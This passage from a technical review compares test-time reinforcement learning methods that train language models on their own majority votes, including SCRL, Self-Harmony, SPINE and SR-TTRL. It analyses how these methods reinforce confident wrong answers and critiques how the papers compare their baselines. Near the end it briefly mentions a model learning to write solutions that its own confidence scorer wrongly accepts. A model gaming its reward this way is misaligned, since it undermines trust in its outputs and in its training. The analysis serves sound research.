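This is 0.33 for an answer with 90% of the samples but 3 for an answer with 10%. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, therefore propose SCRL, which withholds the positive reward when the vote is weak. It has three rules:

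1. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points.
2. An answer with less than 12.5% of the samples gets a negative label, but only if the model's token entropy while writing it was at or above the average for that question.
3. The size of each reward depends on the answer's share of the samples, p, and on how its entropy, H, compares with the question's average, H̄.

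$$R = p\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{positive}\} + (p-0.125)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{negative}\} - 0.1\,(H-\bar H)$$

In the eight-sample example, the wrong answer 7 has exactly 37.5% of the samples and leads 12 by exactly 12.5 points, so it just misses a positive label. The answers 5, 9 and 30 have exactly 12.5% each and narrowly avoid a negative one. That leaves only the entropy term. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the term's factor of 0.1, so the term is stronger than the gentle bias Yan and colleagues describe. As the formulas stand, SCRL trains the model at full strength towards whichever answer the model wrote with the least uncertainty, rather than skipping the question.

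SCRL's first rule doesn't filter out a wrong answer that most samples share. If the wrong answer, 7, had 60% of the samples and the correct answer, 12, had 10%, SCRL would reward 7 and might also penalise 12. To avoid this, it would need evidence other than how often each answer appears. A small set of labelled questions could show how often top answers with more than 37.5% of the samples are right, but not which ones are wrong on unlabelled questions.

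The negative labels were almost always correct when Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AMC. That is easy to achieve, because at most one answer to each question is right and rare answers are seldom the right one. The labels still seem to help, since accuracy without them fell from 41.5% to 37.7% on AMC and from 8.4% to 1.2% on AIME 2025. The AIME drop is about two questions out of 30.

With 64 votes per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over five benchmarks to 49.3%, compared with 41.4% for TTRL. About four fifths of the difference came from Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems on which the TTRL run broke down. On the other four, SCRL's average lead was 1.9 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored four points lower than TTRL on Minerva. Yan and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the physics knowledge and that rounding split its correct answers into several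 versions, leaving few answers that passed the threshold.

PC-Dr.DPO, from Wang and colleagues, also adjusts training when votes are split, but it makes updates more cautious instead of withholding them. It targets only errors caused by chance in sampling. It replaces GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, making the one that matches the pseudo-label more likely relative to the one that does not.

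For each pair i, let ν_i measure how far the model already favours the matching response, compared with a reference model. A value of 0.5 means no change from the reference. The weight of the pair is

$$w_i \propto \nu_i^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 2\kappa,$$

where κ is the majority answer's share of the samples. A small majority gives a low β, which shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks in the labelled order. Those pairs have smaller gradients, so the update tends to shrink.

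This softening may be weaker than the formula suggests. The reference is the model at the start of the step, so at the first gradient update every ν is 0.5 and every pair has the same weight, whatever β is. The vote's size can make a difference only in later updates within the same step. Wang and colleagues found that a constant β lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. They report no repeated runs, so some of the drop could be noise.

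Another part of the method could make confident mistakes harder to correct. When all the samples for a question agree, the program stores those responses. If a later vote favours a different answer, the program discards the new pairs and trains the model on the stored responses. This keeps the model from forgetting right answers, and it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. But it also preserves unanimous wrong answers, so a model that began to prefer the right answer would be trained back toward the wrong one.

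Wang and colleagues report a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025 in which nearly every majority answer was wrong. Label accuracy stayed close to zero while agreement rose towards 100%, and test accuracy fell to zero. They say that correcting such majorities generally requires outside supervision.

### Agreement across paraphrases

A mistake may depend on how a question is worded. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, assume that the model gives the right answer about equally often when the wording changes, while the frequency of each wrong answer varies. Their method works as follows:

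1. The model answers the original question several times.
2. In a second set of responses, it rewrites the question and then answers its own version.
3. The program computes each answer's share in the two sets, p₀ and p₁, and takes the answer with the highest harmonic mean as the pseudo-label.
4. GRPO rewards the responses in both sets that match it, with small deductions in the second set for poor formatting and for paraphrases that fall short on a measure of variety.

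$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{2}{1/p_0 + 1/p_1}$$

The harmonic mean is low when either share is low, and it counts as zero if either share is zero. Suppose that in the running example, one of eight responses to paraphrased versions gave 7 and two gave 12.

| Answer | Share, original | Share, paraphrased | Share of all 16 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (wrong) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
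| 12 (right) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Pooling the samples gives a tie, but 12 has the higher harmonic mean. If 7 had kept its lead in the paraphrased set, it would have won. An answer that leads in both sets always gets the highest score, because the harmonic mean rises with both shares. Self-Harmony can therefore correct mistakes that depend on the wording, but not mistakes that persist across wordings. To correct those, the paraphrase would have to expose the mistake, for example by spelling out a condition that the model keeps missing, and writing such a paraphrase would require knowing what the mistake is.

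The supporting theorem also excludes these cases. It assumes that no answer has an average share of half or more, on the grounds that ordinary voting can already solve questions where one does, but voting solves them only if the majority is right.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report improvements on "confident incorrect" questions, where a wrong answer won more than half of the base model's votes. Plain voting with the base model should get almost none of these right, but in their table the four-billion-parameter base model gets 75% to 77% right this way. The questions therefore can't fit that description, and the result is not evidence that the method corrects confident mistakes.

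The harmonic mean also contributes only a small part of the method's advantage. Replacing it with ordinary majority voting, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B-Base.

Paraphrasing can add errors too. To check that the rewritten questions kept their meaning, Wang and colleagues gave 200 problems and their paraphrases to two stronger models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the originals to 87.3% on the paraphrases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 99.2% to 87.9%. Since both models solved nearly all the originals, roughly one paraphrase in nine seems to have changed the problem or made it harder to understand, though Wang and colleagues take the 89% agreement between versions as a sign of good paraphrases. On those questions, the answers to the paraphrase may no longer support a right answer to the original.

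Co-rewarding (see the previous section) uses paraphrases differently. In the first of its three versions, Zhang and colleagues take separate majority votes on the original question and its paraphrase, then use each result as the pseudo-label for the other. If the original produced 7 and the paraphrase 12, the program would reward 12 on the original and 7 on the paraphrase. The two updates would partly oppose each other, which should slow the move towards either answer. If both produced 7, swapping the labels would have no effect.

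The second version takes its votes from a teacher, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the trained model's past weights, so a sudden shift in the model's answers takes time to affect the labels. This is a compromise between fixed labels, which become outdated, and votes from the current model, which can collapse with it. The third version combines the paraphrases with the teacher. All three mainly protect against collapse, since a teacher built from the model's own past will usually share its long-standing mistakes. They also don't always beat plain voting. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH, the three versions scored between 13.3% and 15.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for voting.

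### Updating only some tokens

*SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) keeps TTRL's vote but changes which tokens the model learns from. Wu, George and colleagues argue that most tokens only continue a line of reasoning, while a few determine where it goes next. They therefore update the model only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response.

They also try to keep the entropy of those tokens within a band from its 10th percentile to its median, so about half of the selected tokens start above the band and only a tenth below it. One penalty pushes tokens below the band towards more uncertainty, and another pushes tokens above it towards less. Unless the two penalties have very different weights, this part of the method mostly reduces uncertainty, although its stated purpose includes preserving exploration.

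Both parts seemed to help. Averaged over GPQA and two benchmarks with images, accuracy was 27.6% with TTRL, 30.8% with selective updates and 34.0% with the band added. On GPQA, TTRL's responses shrank quickly during training, while SPINE's shortened only a little. SPINE probably doesn't update on most of the tokens in the final answer, because a model usually gives its answer high probability by the end of its reasoning. That would make it similar to the method of Ye and colleagues, which blocks updates on answer tokens.

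None of this changes which answer gets the reward. If the majority is wrong, SPINE trains the model to make the reasoning choices that lead to the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce faulty reasoning when the consensus is consistently wrong. Fixing this would require a better label, which selecting tokens can't provide.

### Correct answers that lost the vote

Self-reflective TTRL (SR-TTRL) is the only one of these methods that can directly overturn a large majority. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues group the samples by final answer and keep one response from each group. The model summarises these responses, compares them and picks the most plausible one, and the answer in that response becomes the pseudo-label. In the running example, the model would choose between 7, 12, 5, 9 and 30, and 7 would get no advantage from having the most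 votes.

The new information is the model's judgement of the reasoning, which has to be more reliable than the answers it writes. This fails if every sample gives the same wrong answer, because there is only one candidate to choose. It can also fail if the model made a mistake because it believes something false, since it may find the faulty solution convincing for the same reason. In Phalod's tests, a model's verdict on its own answer ranged from very informative to worse than guessing, depending on the model and benchmark.

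Ignoring the counts also has a drawback when the majority is right. If 60 of 64 samples give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one, a majority vote is certain to be correct, but the model still has to pick one of five candidates. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) reports a similar problem in earlier models. Self-reflection made them less likely to follow the majority, which lowered accuracy when most of the candidate responses were right.

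Wu and colleagues report that SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, which is 9.1 points above TTRL, or nearly three of the 30 questions. This implies a TTRL score of 46.7%, the same as Zuo and colleagues published for this model, although their starting score was lower, at 26.9%. If Wu and colleagues took the TTRL score from that paper, the two methods may not have had the same set-up.

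Another approach is to weight the votes by confidence. Another paper with the main title *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SCOPE, which gives more weight to reasoning whose steps the model wrote with high confidence. SCOPE also divides the samples into subgroups that can have different pseudo-labels, to preserve some variety. The weighting could let a minority answer win if the model was more confident in the steps that led to it. But in Althoubi's tests of simpler weighting methods, the weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

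### Why so many methods win

Four of these methods have results for many combinations of model and benchmark. RENT and Intuitor in the table are the confidence rewards described earlier, and Co-Reward is the paraphrase version of Co-rewarding. LMSI and SEALONG fine-tune a model on its own most consistent responses.

| Method | Result | Main baselines | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRL | Ahead in 16 of 20 settings | TTRL | Average of 16 samples; peak score for TTRL runs that broke down |
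| PC-Dr.DPO | Best or equal in 24 of 30 | RENT, TTRL, Co-Reward | Average of 32 samples; final score for every method |
| Self-Harmony | First in 28 of 30 | Intuitor, RENT, TTRL, Co-Reward | Average of 16 samples; peak score for baselines that declined |
| SPINE | Ahead in 14 of 14 | TTRL, LMSI, SEALONG | One greedy answer |

The totals include some results that are not clear wins. PC-Dr.DPO led in 18 of its 24 settings and tied in four, and every method collapsed in the other two. In one of the ties, on GPQA, the best trained models scored 28.8%, below the untrained model's 29.6%. Self-Harmony's 28 first places include three ties and one lead of 0.01 points.

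All four methods can beat TTRL without any of them being better than the others. Every paper in the table uses TTRL as a baseline, and none tests its method against any of the other three. Even the PC-Dr.DPO paper, which came after the Self-Harmony paper and shares two authors with it, does not compare the two methods.

The strength of the baselines also depends on who runs them. Two of the papers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, starting from nearly the same accuracy:

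| Paper | Before | TTRL | Co-Reward | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-Dr.DPO | 40.3 | 57.4 | 49.3 | 58.4 |
| Self-Harmony | 39.8 | 46.4 | 55.2 | 55.4 |

TTRL scored eight points higher than Co-Reward in one paper and nine points lower in the other. TTRL also scored higher in the PC-Dr.DPO paper than Self-Harmony did in the Self-Harmony paper. The papers used different training lengths and sampling settings, so this doesn't show that TTRL is the better method. But the same baseline varied by 11 points between papers, more than most of the improvements they report.

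SPINE has a similar problem. Wu, George and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 77.0% on MATH-500, compared with 66.4% in their own TTRL run. But Zuo and colleagues had reported 80.0% for ordinary TTRL with the same model, also with greedy decoding. Zuo and colleagues used 64 votes per question and the SPINE tests used eight, so SPINE may partly make up for a weak vote.

Results also depend on which checkpoint is scored. PC-Dr.DPO scores every method at the end of training, which penalises baselines that rise and then collapse. This is realistic, because someone without labels wouldn't know when to stop. Self-Harmony uses the peak score for declining baselines, which is more generous to them. The totals from the two papers therefore aren't comparable.

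Authors also have more chances to tune their own method. SCRL compared four combinations of thresholds on AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, which are also test sets in its main results. The combination it used gave the best accuracy. Self-Harmony used the same two reward settings in most experiments but different ones in a few. If the authors chose these values by looking at test accuracy, someone without labels couldn't expect to do as well.

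The totals are reasonable evidence that plain TTRL can be improved, particularly in runs that would otherwise collapse, but poor evidence about which repair is best. They also don't show how often a method corrected a confident mistake. To measure that, researchers would have to identify the questions with large wrong majorities before training and count how many ended up right. They would also have to compare the result with plain TTRL, because training on other questions can fix some of these mistakes without any repair.

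### Adding outside information

A confident mistake and a confident right answer look the same in the votes, so correcting the mistake reliably requires outside evidence. Tool verification gets this evidence from a program such as a code interpreter. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists work by Liao and colleagues that uses external tools this way to address failures of majority voting in TTRL.

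For example, suppose a program repeats the calculations in the running example and confirms only the two samples that answered 12. If confirmed samples counted double, 12 would have four votes and 7 would have three. The number of samples behind each answer would no longer decide the result alone, though overturning a larger majority would require giving confirmed samples more extra weight.

How much a tool adds depends on what it checks. An interpreter does arithmetic independently of the model, but the model usually writes the code. If the model misread the question, its code may correctly compute the wrong quantity and confirm the mistake. Interpreters are therefore better at catching calculation errors than misunderstandings. Running code would rarely correct a factual misconception, for which the model would need a reliable reference text.

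He and colleagues explored a related idea, self-verification, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 4, 6, 7 and 25 and a target of 99, one solution is 25 × 4 − (7 − 6). Finding it takes searching, but checking it takes only three operations. They class rewards that exploit this difference as external, and regard their results as preliminary evidence that external rewards can avoid the limits of intrinsic ones.

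Whether that label fits depends on what does the checking. A short program could provide an external check by evaluating the expression and confirming that it uses the numbers correctly. The name "self-verification" suggests that the model did the checking instead. If so, the reward was intrinsic in the sense used here, because nothing outside the model decided it.

Countdown would still be a favourable case for such a reward. A model that struggles to find a solution may be good at checking three sums, so its verdicts would contain information that its votes lack. But success on a task that is so easy to check would be weak evidence about GPQA or common misconceptions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. A model that trains on its own verdicts might also learn to write solutions that it wrongly accepts, as happened with the frozen confidence scorer in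 Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

### A test before training

An alternative to repairing the reward is to test beforehand whether a model is likely to benefit from reinforcement learning. He et al. propose a measure called the Model Collapse Step, which is the number of steps a model can train on an intrinsic reward before it collapses. They reason that a model lasts longer if its confidence is a better guide to correctness, and that such a model should also gain more from reinforcement learning in general. They tested seven models, using 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

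Identifying the collapse might require labels, even though the reward in this test does not, because only someone with the true answers can see reward accuracy fall. Without them, the best signs are probably a sudden jump in the majority reward and the same final answer appearing across many questions.

The result also depends on the set-up. In He and colleagues' experiments, changing the training settings moved one model's collapse from within 20 steps to about step 1,000. Models can therefore be compared only if they train on the same data with the same settings. If a model hasn't collapsed when the test ends, the test gives only a minimum for its score.

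The test's main limitation is that it describes a model's behaviour over a whole training set, so it can't show whether the model's majority answers are right on a particular task. A model that lasts a long time on competition mathematics may still base its answers to a set of physics questions on the same misconception. Even the answer format can matter, as in Fan and colleagues' AMC runs.

Running the test on the task itself might not help, because many test sets are small and training on a few dozen questions often doesn't lead to collapse. He and colleagues, for example, trained a model on 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong, and it didn't collapse.
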